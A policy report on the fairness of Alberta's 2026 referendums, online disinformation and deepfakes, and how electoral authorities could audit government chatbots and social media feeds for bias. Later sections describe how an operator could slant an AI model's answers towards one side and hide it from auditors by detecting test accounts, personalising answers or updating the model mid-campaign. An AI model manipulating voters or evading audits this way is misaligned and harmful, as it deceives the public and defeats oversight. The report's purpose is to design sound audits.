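| 1. Control over immigration | "more sustainable levels" | 65–26 | 54.8 | 35.8 |
| 2. Limits on who can use provincial programmes | None obvious | 58–32 | 52.5 | 34.3 |
| 3. A 12-month wait for social support | Opens by assuming that citizens keep their access | 60–26 | 53.1 | 34.8 |
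| 4. Charges for health care and education | "reasonable fee" | 60–28 | 51.8 | 33.9 |
| 5. Proof of citizenship to vote | None obvious | 66–24 | 58.1 | 38.1 |
| 6. Provinces select judges | None obvious | 45–31 | 45.4 | 29.6 |
| 7. Abolish the Senate | "unelected" | 39–33 | 47.3 | 30.9 |
| 8. Opt out of federal programmes | "intrude" | 41–40 | 42.4 | 27.7 |
| 9. Priority for provincial laws | "federal interference" | 46–33 | 44.2 | 28.9 |

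Loaded wording did not guarantee a Yes. Yes did worst on Question 8, which had some of the most slanted language, and best on Question 5, one of the most plainly worded. But the questions covered different subjects, and no group of voters received neutral versions, so we cannot tell from the results how many votes the wording added.

Yes won Question 4 by 73,318 votes, so about 36,700 people changing sides would have reversed the result. If the word "reasonable" and the reassuring opening persuaded one voter in 56 to switch from No to Yes, they decided the outcome. Another 149,461 ballots on that question were blank or invalid, about twice the winning margin. Some of those voters may have been confused, and others may have abstained on purpose.

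### Thresholds and timing

The rule for deciding who has won can matter more than the wording. Denmark requires a Yes from 40 per cent of the electorate to change its constitution, and none of the five questions that Albertans approved would have met that threshold. The closest, on proof of citizenship, reached 38.1 per cent. Alberta's questions did not amend a constitution by themselves, though, so they may not have needed so strict a test.

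A threshold matters most when few people vote. In 2002 the government of British Columbia mailed ballots asking voters whether they agreed with eight principles for treaties with Indigenous peoples. One was that private property should not be expropriated for treaty settlements. More than 80 per cent of the ballots supported all eight, but only 35.84 per cent of voters had returned them, so an 80 per cent Yes represented about 29 per cent of registered voters.

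Turnout on Alberta's separation question was 70.4 per cent, the highest in a provincewide vote since at least 1975 (Farrell 2026, *Final numbers in*). All ten questions were on the same day, so people who came to vote on separation could also answer the other nine, and nearly all did.

Combining the votes may have hurt the government. In three rural districts where the separation option drew between 40 and 45 per cent, more than 70 per cent voted Yes on Question 1, against 54.8 per cent across the province. If supporters of separation tended to vote Yes on immigration, a separation question that brought out many of their opponents would have reduced the Yes share. Three districts are weak evidence, and results by district cannot show how individuals voted. Still, a beneficiary who controls the date can decide which questions share a ballot, and will probably try to guess which voters each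 question will bring out.

### Changing the law and paying for the vote

Until late 2025, Alberta's law on citizens' petitions barred unconstitutional proposals. Between December 4 and 10 of that year, the government took Bill 14, the Justice Statutes Amendment Act, through the legislature. The government used three motions to limit debate to one hour for each remaining stage, according to Alberta Watch's *Referendum Cost Breakdown*, a site that tallies the public cost of the separation vote.

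The referendum took place ten months later, within the Revised Code's one-year delay for changes to fundamental rules. Changing which proposals citizens may put forward would arguably count as such a change. But the delay would not have kept the separation question off the ballot, because cabinet put it there without relying on a petition. A one-year delay therefore gives little protection where the government has another way to put a question on the ballot.

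Elections Alberta had to run a vote that its budget did not cover. It projected a cost of 84,268,919 dollars (Elections Alberta, 2026). Johnson and Farrell (2026), in *Elections Alberta pegs cost of separation referendum at $84 million*, compared this with roughly 37 million for the 2023 general election. In early November, more than two weeks after the vote, a legislative committee approved a supplementary budget of 59,552,176 dollars. Of this, 49,558,434 was for the referendum, 9 million for preparing the 2027 election and 993,742 for extra organisational capacity.

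So nearly three-fifths of the referendum's cost depended on money that politicians had not yet approved when people voted. They later approved it, and there is no sign that anyone used the shortfall to pressure the agency. But an authority in that position would have good reason to hesitate before ordering, say, an expensive test of the government's question or an audit of its chatbot.

### When a company sets the rules

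A company that asks its users to approve a change in its own powers can write the question, choose the threshold and decide who hears about the vote. For example, a platform with 100 million users might want wider rights over their data, and promise to drop the plan if at least 25 million people vote and a majority objects. If only five million vote, the company can go ahead under its own rules even if 90 per cent of those voters say No.

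On the platform, the company's change goes through if too few people vote, whereas in Denmark a proposal to change the constitution fails if too few people support it. An authority reviewing any threshold should therefore look first at what happens if voters do not reach it. The company also controls the notices that tell users about the vote, so it could keep turnout below the threshold by making those notices hard to find. Electoral authorities generally have no say over private votes like this one.

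### Choosing the wording with AI

Language models could make it much cheaper to search for a favourable question. A government could ask a model to write 200 versions of Question 1, then answer each one in the role of several thousand different Albertans (researchers call these simulated respondents). The government would keep the version with the most Yes answers. It could do the same with polls of real people, but those cost far more and leave contracts, invoices and respondents who may talk about them.

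No government appears to have chosen a referendum question this way, at least publicly. Its success would depend on how closely the simulated answers match real votes, and Alberta's results give some reason for doubt. The August poll surveyed real people and found Yes ahead on all nine questions, but Yes lost on four of them, so a model that reproduced the poll perfectly would have been wrong about those four.

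A beneficiary may not need an accurate forecast, though, because choosing between wordings only requires knowing which one does better. A model that overstated support by ten points for every version would still rank them correctly. The ranking could be wrong if the model's errors vary with the wording, for instance if a word like "sustainable" shifts its answers more than it shifts people's. Only a test on real voters would reveal such errors.

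An electoral authority could ask the government to disclose every wording it tried and every test it ran, but a government that tested in private could easily leave some out. The power to rewrite the question is a better defence, because the government then gains little from finding a favourable wording. A commission that can only accept or reject the question offers weaker protection, because the government can search for the most favourable wording the commission will accept, and a model could help it predict what the commission will reject.

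## Informing voters and policing AI content in the campaign

Even when a commission has made the question fair, voters still need to know what a Yes vote would change. Ireland's Electoral Reform Act 2022 set up an independent Electoral Commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin, and made it responsible for explaining the subject of each referendum to the public. The Venice Commission's Revised Code also calls for voters to receive the views of both sides.

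In Alberta, much of the official information came from the government, which wanted a Yes vote. It mailed voters a booklet on the ten questions and ran an advertising campaign. The Canadian Press reported in *Experts eye Alberta referendum* (2026) that Premier Danielle Smith pointed to this traditional publicity as her government's response to AI-generated misinformation. Opposition leader Naheed Nenshi replied that the booklet was itself misleading. It put the cost of temporary residents' health care and education at 1 billion dollars a year, without giving a source or mentioning the taxes that temporary workers pay.

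### Ireland's dormant powers

The Irish Act also contains much stronger powers over what other people publish online. Under Part 5, the Electoral Commission could order a platform to remove, correct or label content, have access to it blocked, demand information from platforms, and issue notices against undisclosed bots. Ignoring a notice would be an offence, and anyone affected could go to an appeal panel or seek judicial review. These powers, listed in the Law Reform Commission's consolidated text *Electoral Reform Act 2022* (2022, updated to October 2025), apply to referendums as well as elections.

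But Part 5 has no effect until a minister brings it into force. In January 2023 the responsible minister told the Irish parliament that this had not happened and that the government had notified a draft to the European Commission (Oireachtas, 2023). The Commission objected to several of the sections on online content, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *The Electoral Reform Act 2022*. In June 2024 the minister went back to Cabinet for approval to move Part 5 forward, according to The Journal's *Electoral Commission to be given new powers to tackle online misinformation*, and Ireland notified it to the Commission again with planned amendments. That November, the Irish Statute Book's *Electoral Reform Act 2022 (Commencement) Order 2024* (2024) brought into force only the remaining rules on political donations.

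The Electoral Commission's *Electoral Integrity* web page describes Part 5 as not yet commenced, and no later order appears to have changed that. The Commission's Part 5 powers, which range from monitoring online disinformation to ordering its removal, therefore seem not to have been in force for Ireland's presidential election of October 2025.

The amended version may also be narrower than the original. The European Commission's *Part 5 of the Electoral Reform Act 2022* (2024) describes notices against "electoral process disinformation" and inauthentic behaviour. On a natural reading, these terms cover a false polling date but not a false account of what a referendum proposal would do, though the latter may well do more damage in a ratification vote.

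### Contradictory chatbot answers in Alberta

Albertans who distrusted the government's booklet could ask a chatbot instead. *Alberta's Referendum, Online* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) examined what they would have found. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published the study, which covers only the question on separation from Canada, on 10 September, less than six weeks before the vote. The researchers collected posts from five platforms going back to January 2025, identified the accounts that attracted the most engagement, and measured how many images were AI-generated. They also put voters' questions to ChatGPT and to Google's AI Overview, which displays an AI-written summary with search results. They used Anthropic's Claude for parts of the data analysis and checked its work.

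The two AI tools gave unpredictable and conflicting answers about half the time when asked about the possible effects of separation. Aengus Bridgman, one of the researchers, told The Canadian Press that they had asked whether taxes would go up and what would happen to pensions. The answer on taxes could change from yes to no a few hours later, although nothing in Alberta had changed. Bridgman attributed this to constant changes in the data behind the answers.

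Nobody knows what taxes would be in an independent Alberta, because they would depend on negotiations and on governments that do not exist yet. The tools were therefore wrong to give a confident Yes or No, whichever they chose. A good answer would explain this uncertainty and set out what the estimates depend on.

Inconsistency is different from bias. If a chatbot tells half its users that taxes would rise and the other half that they would fall, it misinforms many people but may have little effect on the overall result. Someone who controlled the chatbot and stood to gain from the result would want it to mislead everyone in the same direction. A voter who sees only one answer cannot tell whether the chatbot is unreliable or slanted.

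Elections Alberta warns on its website that chatbots and AI search tools are not official sources and often cite incorrect ones. The warning is accurate, but the people who most need it ask a chatbot instead of visiting the website. An electoral authority would reach more of them if AI assistants linked to its official explanation whenever someone asked about the vote. OpenAI says it has partnerships to give users accurate information during elections. Such partnerships depend on the company's goodwill, and a government that had slanted its own assistant would have no reason to offer such a partnership.

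### Images, influencers and foreign channels

Some campaign material was also made with AI. Among pro-independence posts on X, the share of images made with AI grew 3.5-fold from January 2025, and in some Facebook groups AI images made up nearly a third of those shared. The increase on X is hard to interpret without a starting level, because it could mean a rise from 2 to 7 per cent or from 10 to 35 per cent. AI images are also not necessarily deceptive, since a cartoon of a politician in a cowboy hat, for example, is unlikely to mislead anyone.

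Ross and colleagues found that 114 accounts received about half of all engagement in the online argument. Of these, 66 favoured independence and 29 favoured staying. The pro-independence accounts drew about 80 per cent of the engagement on relevant posts, against about 10 per cent for the other side. Yet in October only a quarter of voters chose to start the separation process. An authority that judged public opinion, or the effect of a campaign, by counting likes and shares would have been badly wrong. Support for separation might still have been lower without the posts.

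The study found no evidence that the United States or Russia was running a covert, coordinated or disproportionate campaign on the issue. This finding concerns public posts up to early September, so it cannot rule out a campaign in private messages or in the last weeks before the vote. Open American involvement, however, rose sharply in late August, during a trade war between Canada and the United States. DisinfoWatch's *Foreign interference targeting Canada and Alberta* gives a more alarming account, describing American engagement as escalating and, in places, converging with Russia's. But it also calls that engagement overt.

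Some foreign activity was hidden and commercial. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) described a network of 20 inauthentic YouTube channels that promoted secession and US annexation to Albertans and had nearly 40 million views. The researchers connected the channels to a Dutch-based business that made money from the traffic. Some channels hired American voice actors to pose as Albertans. YouTube later removed the channels. An electoral authority looking only for hostile governments would have missed this network, and a law aimed at foreign states might not have covered it.

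### The Connolly deepfake

During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that the election was cancelled and that she was withdrawing. It urged her supporters not to vote. Connolly went on to win.

This case is about as easy as an authority will get, because anyone could check whether the election was still on, the supposed speaker could deny the video, and no one had to weigh up a political argument. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, used the video to explain the commission's role. It wants to deal with falsehoods that could undermine the running of the election, but does not want to referee candidates' rival claims.

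Even easy cases need a fast response. The UK commission aims to alert candidates to a significant deepfake within three hours, because that is roughly how long one takes to go viral. Finding whoever made it usually takes weeks or months.

If the same kind of video appeared in the invented country and told No supporters that the government had cancelled the referendum, it would have to keep about 180,000 of them at home to decide the result by itself. If it reached 100,000 No supporters an hour for twelve hours, 1.2 million would see it, and 15 per cent of them would have to believe it and stay at home. If the platform removed it after six hours, the required share would rise to 30 per cent, and after three hours to 60 per cent. Real videos do not spread at a steady rate, and a later correction would win some voters back, but removing a video a few hours sooner can still reduce a serious threat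 to a minor one.

Platforms did not respond reliably in Ireland when researchers from the research group EDMO Ireland reported content that seemed to break the platforms' own rules. The researchers used a rapid response system that the platforms had joined voluntarily, under which companies review reports as a priority but need not act on them. According to the group's *New report examines if tech companies acted to protect Ireland's 2025 presidential election* (2026), platforms acted on half of all the reported items, but on only 13 of the 85 that the researchers had classed as electoral disinformation. They also acted on half of the AI-generated items, though only YouTube and TikTok acted on any of these.

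The researchers chose which items to report, so these figures are not removal rates for false content in general, and a platform may sometimes have had a fair reason to disagree. These caveats do less to explain the contrast with illegal content, since platforms removed or geographically restricted every illegal item. This suggests that platforms can act when the law requires it, and it is the best argument for giving an authority binding powers.

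Most responses came within 24 hours, and TikTok's took six hours on average, but many items stayed up for days. A response within a day may be acceptable a month before the vote, but it is useless on the last evening of the campaign.

### Which falsehoods an authority can stop

Australia's electoral commissioner, Jeff Pope, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that his commission could stop misleading content only if it concerned the casting of a vote. AAP's *'Biting heads off puppies'* (2026) reported that one member of parliament asked about deepfakes of the prime minister handing a bag of cash to "someone dodgy" or biting the head off a puppy. Pope said the commission had no power over either, but could act against a deepfake of a senior politician giving false instructions for filling in the ballot paper.

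Pope did not ask for much more. One possibility was to require labels on deepfakes, but a complete ban might breach the implied freedom of political communication in Australia's constitution. The more judgements the commission had to make, the more people would challenge its impartiality. The commission also counts the votes, so people who thought it had taken sides over a campaign video could stop trusting the result.

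British law prohibits falsely stating, for electoral advantage, that a candidate has withdrawn, which closely fits the Connolly video. *When Electoral Lies Become Justiciable* (Barajas-Servin, 2026) explains that this rule accompanies a narrow ban on false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. A referendum has no candidates, so a rule written for them might not cover a faked video of the No campaign's leader conceding defeat.

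Barajas-Servin would extend the law, but only to deception that a court can identify without deciding who is right about politics. That covers falsehoods about how to vote, demonstrably false claims in controlled campaign material, and synthetic impersonation. For a fake video, the court would decide only whether the person said or did what the recording shows. South Australia already has a rule against electoral advertisements that present materially inaccurate and misleading claims as fact. The rule doesn't cover opinions or predictions. The state's electoral commissioner can ask the advertiser to withdraw or retract the claim.

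The Venice Commission's 2024 Declaration and its *Report on freedom of expression, prohibition of hate speech* both recommend a deepfake ban that covers deceptive AI-generated content in general, not just fake recordings of real people. The ban could therefore apply to a chatbot's written answer.

The table applies these approaches to a vote on extending a government's term. The entries for Australia and the Declaration assume that the same rules would cover referendums.

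| Content | Australia's commission, as Pope described it | Barajas-Servin's categories | 2024 Declaration's deepfake ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video of the No leader announcing that the vote is off | Probably covered, as it concerns voting | Covered | Covered |
| Fake video of the No leader taking a bribe | Not covered | Covered as impersonation | Covered |
| Yes leaflet, written by a person, giving the wrong length for the extension | Not covered | Covered if demonstrably false | Not covered, as no AI was involved |
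| Government chatbot giving the wrong length for the extension | Not covered | Unclear, unless it counts as campaign material | Probably covered if deliberate |
| Government chatbot leaving out every argument for No | Not covered | Not covered, as nothing it states is false | Arguable |
| Minister predicting chaos if No wins | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All three approaches would catch a copy of the Connolly video. They are much less useful against a beneficiary that controls the assistant, because it can mislead voters by choosing what the assistant's answers include, without stating anything false.

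### Wales legislates and London declines

Since 27 June 2026, Welsh ministers have had a legal duty to ban false or misleading statements of fact intended to affect who wins seats in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. No part of the United Kingdom has a prohibition that broad. Wales has not yet decided what the ban will cover, and it will not exist until ministers write it into an order and the Senedd approves it, which should happen before the 2030 election. The duty concerns Senedd elections, so the ban would not cover referendums.

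Ministers drafting the order can decide what counts as a statement of fact, whose statements are covered, whether the order includes misleading statements or only false ones, and whether breaking it is a crime. A Senedd committee objected to creating a criminal offence by order instead of in an Act. There is a political safeguard for now, because the governing party, Plaid Cymru, has 43 of the 96 seats and needs support from others. A government with a majority could define electoral lying without that support, for an election its own party was contesting.

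Canada's experience shows the risk of careless drafting. In 2018 its parliament removed the word "knowingly" from an offence of making certain false claims about candidates and other public figures. An Ontario court ruled that the offence then restricted free expression too much, because a person can intend to influence an election without knowing that a claim is false. Parliament then restored the requirement of knowledge. This concern is even greater for deepfakes, which many people share because they believe them.

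The UK government, by contrast, rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians, saying there is no failsafe way to tell when AI has made something (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). Members of the House of Lords had warned that disinformation was reaching more and more voters. The fact-checking charity Full Fact had already complained, in a briefing on the Elections Bill, that the National Security Act 2023 included an offence of foreign interference but did nothing about political deepfakes made in the UK.

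The government's reason is a good argument against only some bans. Nobody needed software to establish that the Connolly video was false, because the election was going ahead. Saying otherwise would have been just as false if an actor had played the part. A law against false statements about voting can therefore leave AI out of its definition.

Detecting a fake is difficult when the recording shows something that could have happened in private. A politician who appears to accept a bribe will deny it whether the video is fake or genuine. If experts cannot reliably tell which it is, guilty politicians can use a ban on deepfakes to have the evidence taken down.

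### Removal powers in the wrong hands

Suppose a week before the vote in the invented country, somebody leaks a recording of the president telling ministers that the "final" extension will not be the last. The president calls it a deepfake. The government's seven appointees on the electoral commission agree, and order every platform to delete it within an hour. The recording is genuine, but the No campaign cannot prove that before polling day. Meanwhile, the government's AI assistant keeps telling people that the extension is a one-off, and the commission sees no reason to investigate.

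The main objection to giving electoral authorities power over content is that they could use it against only one side. In paragraph 70 of its 2024 Declaration, the Venice Commission warns against using AI to police only the opposition. The paragraph does not mention removal orders, but they would make the same abuse possible. Monitoring software also makes it easier. The UK Electoral Commission has tested an AI system that screens posts for deepfakes, and a captured authority could use a similar system to screen only No supporters' posts.

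The worry extends beyond authoritarian states. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) lists 409 laws, policies and proposals from around the world on false or harmful online information, including 11 introduced in 2016 and 71 in 2025. Newer measures tend to target particular harms, such as deepfakes, and to put more responsibility on platforms, but "truth-policing" remains among the most common approaches. Courts in India and Mongolia have struck down measures that let authorities decide what was true.

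Defenders of removal powers usually reply by asking for narrow definitions. The Venice Commission wants an authority to be able to order the removal only of "clearly defined content", and says restrictions should generally target particular content instead of whole sites. If the law covers only false statements about when, where and how to vote, the commission in the example has no power over the leaked recording. It could still issue an unlawful order, but anyone could see that the recording had nothing to do with voting procedure. A fake recording of the No leader taking a bribe would also stay up. That drawback is probably acceptable in a ratification vote, because the side most likely to control the removal power also has the most to hide.

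Exceptions need to be drafted as carefully as definitions. In paragraph 60, the Venice Commission accepts that a general ban on a site could be justified if a foreign entity runs it and it has repeatedly spread false information to influence an election. A government whose critics publish from exile could try to use that exception against them.

Publishing every order in a register would make abuse easier to see. Each entry should give the content, the rule it broke, the reasons and the name of whoever asked for its removal. If 40 orders hit the No side and none hit Yes, the authority might be biased, or the No side might have told more lies. To judge, outsiders would also need to see the complaints that the authority rejected, because a captured authority can help the side it favours by ignoring complaints about it, and a register of orders alone would not show this. Where publishing a deepfake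 would spread it further, the authority could describe it publicly and give the full copy to observers and both campaigns.

The Venice Commission requires a right of appeal, but on an ordinary legal timetable that right would be worth little to someone whose post was removed two days before the vote. A law could make each removal order lapse after 24 hours unless a court confirmed it. The authority would then have to persuade a judge, and delay would favour publication. On the last day of a campaign, 24 hours is long enough to suppress a story, so the law might require a judge's approval before any removal that day. These rules would not help if whoever benefits from the removals controlled the courts as well as the authority.

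An authority can also respond without removing content, by publishing a correction, alerting the person a deepfake imitates, or ordering a platform to attach a label. These measures take effect more slowly than removal, and they depend on people believing the authority. Ross and colleagues noted before the referendum in Alberta that only 59 per cent were confident that Elections Alberta would run the vote fairly. A captured authority could also issue false corrections, but voters could still see the original and judge it for themselves.

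The censorship objection is weakest where the government is speaking. A law could require any government AI assistant to give the electoral commission's explanation when someone asks about the referendum, link to the full text, and argue for neither side. This would not restrict any citizen's speech. A captured commission might fail to enforce the rule or write a slanted explanation, but it could not use the rule to take down anything the No campaign published.

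## Detecting bias in AI systems and feeds that one side controls

A law requiring a government's AI assistant to argue for neither side is of little use unless somebody can detect when the assistant favors one. An electoral authority may have to look for false posts, ranking bias and slanted chatbot answers, but it can find only the false posts by reading what people publish. A feed's ranking can be strongly biased even if every post in it is true, and outsiders can see a chatbot's answers only to questions they ask it themselves.

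### Searching three million posts

The UK Electoral Commission ran the first large-scale trial of its deepfake detection system from April to June 2026, around the May elections. It searched online content in England, Scotland and Wales for fake audio and video that misled voters about the electoral process or falsely depicted candidates. An innovation unit in the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, helped run the pilot. The software could only flag a post, and a human analyst reviewed each flag before the commission acted. A summary from Arizona State University lists two other tools in the original plan, one to spot coordinated campaigns and one to store flagged posts as evidence.

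Ball reported the results that Rangarajan, the commission's chief executive, gave at a panel discussion in October. The system analysed about 3 million posts and flagged 147. Human reviewers judged ten of those "really quite misleading", and the commission referred them to social media companies or the police.

Ten out of 147 flags is 6.8 per cent, which is tolerable because a few people can review 147 posts, while no commission could read 3 million. The other 137 flags were not necessarily mistakes, since a video can be a deepfake and still mislead nobody. Rangarajan did not say how many of the 137 were harmless fakes and how many were genuine recordings.

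These figures cover only flagged posts, so they cannot show how many misleading posts the system missed. To estimate that, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the unflagged posts. If they checked 3,000 and found nothing misleading, there could still be up to about 3,000 misleading posts among the 3 million, because if one post in a thousand were misleading, a sample that size would contain none of them 5 per cent of the time. To rule out more than ten missed posts with the same confidence, they would have to check over 700,000.

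The commission could test the software more cheaply by adding 100 deepfakes of its own to the material being analysed and counting how many the software flags. Reviewers could also concentrate on the unflagged posts with the most views, since a fake that 40 people saw is unlikely to change a result.

Far more people reported seeing AI content than a total of ten misleading posts might suggest. In a poll for the think tank Demos, 30 per cent of voters said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a candidate or politician before the May elections (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*). Opinium questioned 2,005 adults for the poll, *AI, elections and online misinformation*, in the week before polling day. Both numbers could be right, because one popular fake can reach millions of people, and the poll also counted harmless AI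 images and content that people mistook for AI.

Finding a fake does not mean that anybody can act on it. In October 2025 the British MP George Freeman told the police about a fake video claiming that he was defecting to another party. Mortimer reports that the police replied that the video did not meet the legal test for a crime.

Rangarajan also doubted that an electoral commission should do large-scale social media monitoring itself, and would prefer a national capability that the commission could use. A government agency might do this well in an ordinary election, but in a ratification vote it could answer to the side that would benefit and search selectively. The commission would see only a short list of what the agency had flagged.

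### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Voters who doubt a picture may ask a chatbot whether it is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of this that the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Its researchers asked AI tools to make election fakes, and every tool produced convincing ones. One image showed a made-up raid on a voter registration drive. The researchers then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, and most of the chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves.

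Chatbots did much better with written claims than with pictures. The researchers gave six of them common falsehoods about rigged machines and mass voter fraud, and all six consistently declined to endorse the claims, though they made some factual errors. A chatbot can check a familiar rumour against plenty of published material, but a convincing picture of an invented event may contain nothing to check.

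To make AI-generated images easier to detect, California and the European Union have required them to carry embedded data since early August 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). California also requires companies to offer free detection tools. The Brennan Center repeated its test after the Californian law took effect, and the chatbots still failed. Most of them do not look for the embedded data (Ahmed, 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*).

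Software that looked for labels could confirm that a labelled image came from AI, but it could not confirm that an unlabelled one was real, because somebody might have removed the label. A government that makes fakes with its own model can leave the label off. If voters learn to trust unlabelled images, labelling may even make that government's fakes more convincing.

### When a platform tilts its feed

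At the same panel in October 2026, Rangarajan said the commission thought it had detected "algorithmic bias" to some extent in some social media campaigns. He described a platform that changes its recommendations at election time, without warning, so that users see posts from neighbours with one political view but not another, and conclude that their neighbours have changed their minds. He said there is "no legislative solution in the UK's toolbox at the moment" for this.

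This is a serious claim from the head of an electoral authority, but nobody outside the commission can check it yet, because he did not name the platform and the commission does not appear to have published its evidence. The commission also has no power to stop what it says it found.

An authority can look for ranking bias from outside with test accounts. It might open several hundred new accounts, have each follow equal numbers of Yes and No campaigners, and record what the feed shows each account every day. If the two sides post equally often but Yes posts make up 70 per cent of the posts shown, the feed favours Yes.

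Finding out why a feed favours one side is much harder than showing that it does. In Alberta, where pro-independence accounts drew most of the engagement, a feed that ranked posts purely by engagement would have favoured independence without anyone at the company wanting it to. From outside, this looks the same as deliberate bias. A sudden change in which side the feed favours is better evidence of intent, especially if neither side has started posting more or attracting more engagement. Even then, an engineer may have changed the ranking for reasons unrelated to the vote, and only the company's records would show that.

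Experiments have found different effects of feed ranking on political views. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users saw different content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-week experiment in 2023 with about 5,000 American users of X. Those who moved from a chronological feed to X's algorithm became more conservative on some issues, including the war in Ukraine.

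Users who moved from the algorithm to a chronological feed did not shift back, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. This could make manipulation hard for an electoral authority to detect. A platform could tilt its feed six months before a referendum and restore the old ranking before the campaign opens. New test accounts would then receive a balanced feed, while real voters would still see posts from accounts that the tilted feed had recommended.

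Both experiments compared a company's ordinary algorithm with chronological order, so they give little idea of how much a company could influence a referendum by deliberately tilting its feed towards one side.

### Auditing a chatbot with test questions

An authority can test a chatbot by asking it what voters would ask. Factual errors are the easiest to detect, because the authority knows the right answers. Demos put election questions to five AI services, including ChatGPT and Grok, and 34.1 per cent of the responses contained factual errors, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*. Some gave the wrong election date.

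A slanted answer may contain no errors, so the authority needs people to judge it. One workable procedure has five steps.

1. Write a large set of questions in the words that supporters, opponents and undecided voters use.
2. Put them to the government's assistant and to a comparison assistant that nobody with a stake in the vote controls, starting a new conversation each time.
3. Remove anything that identifies the assistant, and shuffle the answers.
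4. Ask reviewers which side each answer helps more. They must choose one, even if the answer seems balanced.
5. Compare the share of Yes-leaning answers from the two assistants.

The test includes a comparison assistant because a neutral assistant may not score exactly 50 per cent. If the reviewers tend to see a Yes lean where there is none, they will do so for both assistants, and the difference between the two scores will still show whether one leans further towards Yes than the other. Reviewers also need the text of the proposal in front of them, or they will not notice when an answer leaves out how long the extension lasts.

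The authority has to decide in advance how many answers to collect. The usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of independent answers from each assistant, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that lean towards Yes. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the assistants do not differ. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that is really there, so the audit would still miss one real difference in five.

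If a government assistant leans Yes in 55 per cent of its answers and a comparison assistant does so in 50 per cent, the formula gives a sample size of about 1,560 answers from each. The table shows how quickly review time grows as the lean gets smaller, assuming two minutes per answer.

| Share of answers leaning Yes, against 50% | Answers needed from each assistant | Time to review both sets |
|---|---|---|
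| 60% | 385 | 26 hours |
| 55% | 1,560 | 104 hours |
| 52% | 9,800 | 650 hours |
| 51% | 39,200 | 2,600 hours |

An authority with a few trained reviewers can complete the 55 per cent test within a campaign. It could use another AI model to review more answers, but it would then depend on whoever supplies that model.

The formula assumes independent answers, which the authority would not get by asking one question 1,560 times. Suppose it asks 40 questions 40 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,600 answers must then be divided by 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1, or 4.9, so they give about as much precision as 330 independent ones. Putting the same questions to both assistants recovers some of the lost precision, but writing more questions works better.

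The authority should also fix its method before it sees any results. If it tests 20 topics separately, it should expect about one false alarm even from a fair assistant, and a government would be right to complain if the authority published only that one. Publishing the questions in advance would let the government prepare the assistant for them, so the authority could instead lodge a sealed copy with a court and publish it afterwards.

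### How an assistant can pass the audit

Audits can miss bias if the auditors don't get the same answers as voters. An assistant that personalises its answers may know a user's age, district and earlier questions, and a government assistant may be linked to the user's public records. Its operator could slant the answers only for people who seem undecided. New test accounts have no history, so they would get fair answers, and collecting more answers from them would not reveal the slant.

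The operator might also recognise the auditors. Thousands of questions about one referendum, from new accounts used for nothing else, do not look like ordinary use. The authority can make its accounts more realistic by first using them for a few weeks to ask about recipes and bus times. It can also ask volunteers to share their real conversations. But volunteers are not a random sample of voters, and people who distrust the government are probably more willing to take part.

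An audit can also miss a change made to the model during the campaign. If the government updates the assistant the day after an audit finds no bias, the result describes a system that voters no longer use. If the update comes halfway through the audit and raises the share of answers favouring one side from 50 to 55 per cent, the pooled share will be 52.5 per cent, and the authority would need about 6,270 answers from each assistant to detect that bias reliably.

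Daily testing helps detect large changes. An authority that collects 300 answers a day and compares each day with the one before can reliably detect a shift of about 11 percentage points, but it would usually miss a move from 50% to 55%. It would also detect innocent changes, like the contradictory answers on taxes in Alberta.

### The records an authority would need

An authority that could see inside the AI system would have to guess less about bias from the system's answers. It would need several kinds of records, because each kind is incomplete.

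| Record | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's instructions, with dates | An order to put Yes arguments first or avoid a topic | A slant that comes from training |
| Every model version used in the campaign | How each version answers the same questions | Changes to the sources from which the model draws |
| Logs of real conversations | What voters were told, and which voters | Conversations that the operator deleted |
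| Rules for personalisation | Different treatment of undecided voters | Differences that the model learned without a written rule |
| Changes to a feed's ranking, with reasons | Whether a tilt began with a particular decision | Decisions that nobody wrote down |

The model versions are probably the most valuable of these. If a copy of each version is stored, auditors can run the 55 per cent test on all of them, using invented profiles of young, old, decided and undecided voters. Bias is then much harder to hide through personalisation or updates, because the auditors choose the profile and the version.

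The operator must not be able to swap the stored copy for a less biased one, and a hash can prevent this. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. If the operator had to register a hash with the authority each time it changed the model or its instructions, auditors could later check that their copy was the registered one. They would also have to check that the registered model was the one answering voters, for instance by comparing its answers with those in the logs.

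Conversation logs raise a privacy problem, because people reveal their politics when they ask about a referendum. Under EU data protection law, nobody may process data on political beliefs without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. A government could cite this to refuse access to the logs. But the law permits proportionate limits on data protection in the general interest, and *Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework*, by Becker Castellaro, Lleshi and Müller, gives free and fair elections as an example. An authority would rarely need names, because a random sample of conversations without identifying details would show whether the assistant was slanted.

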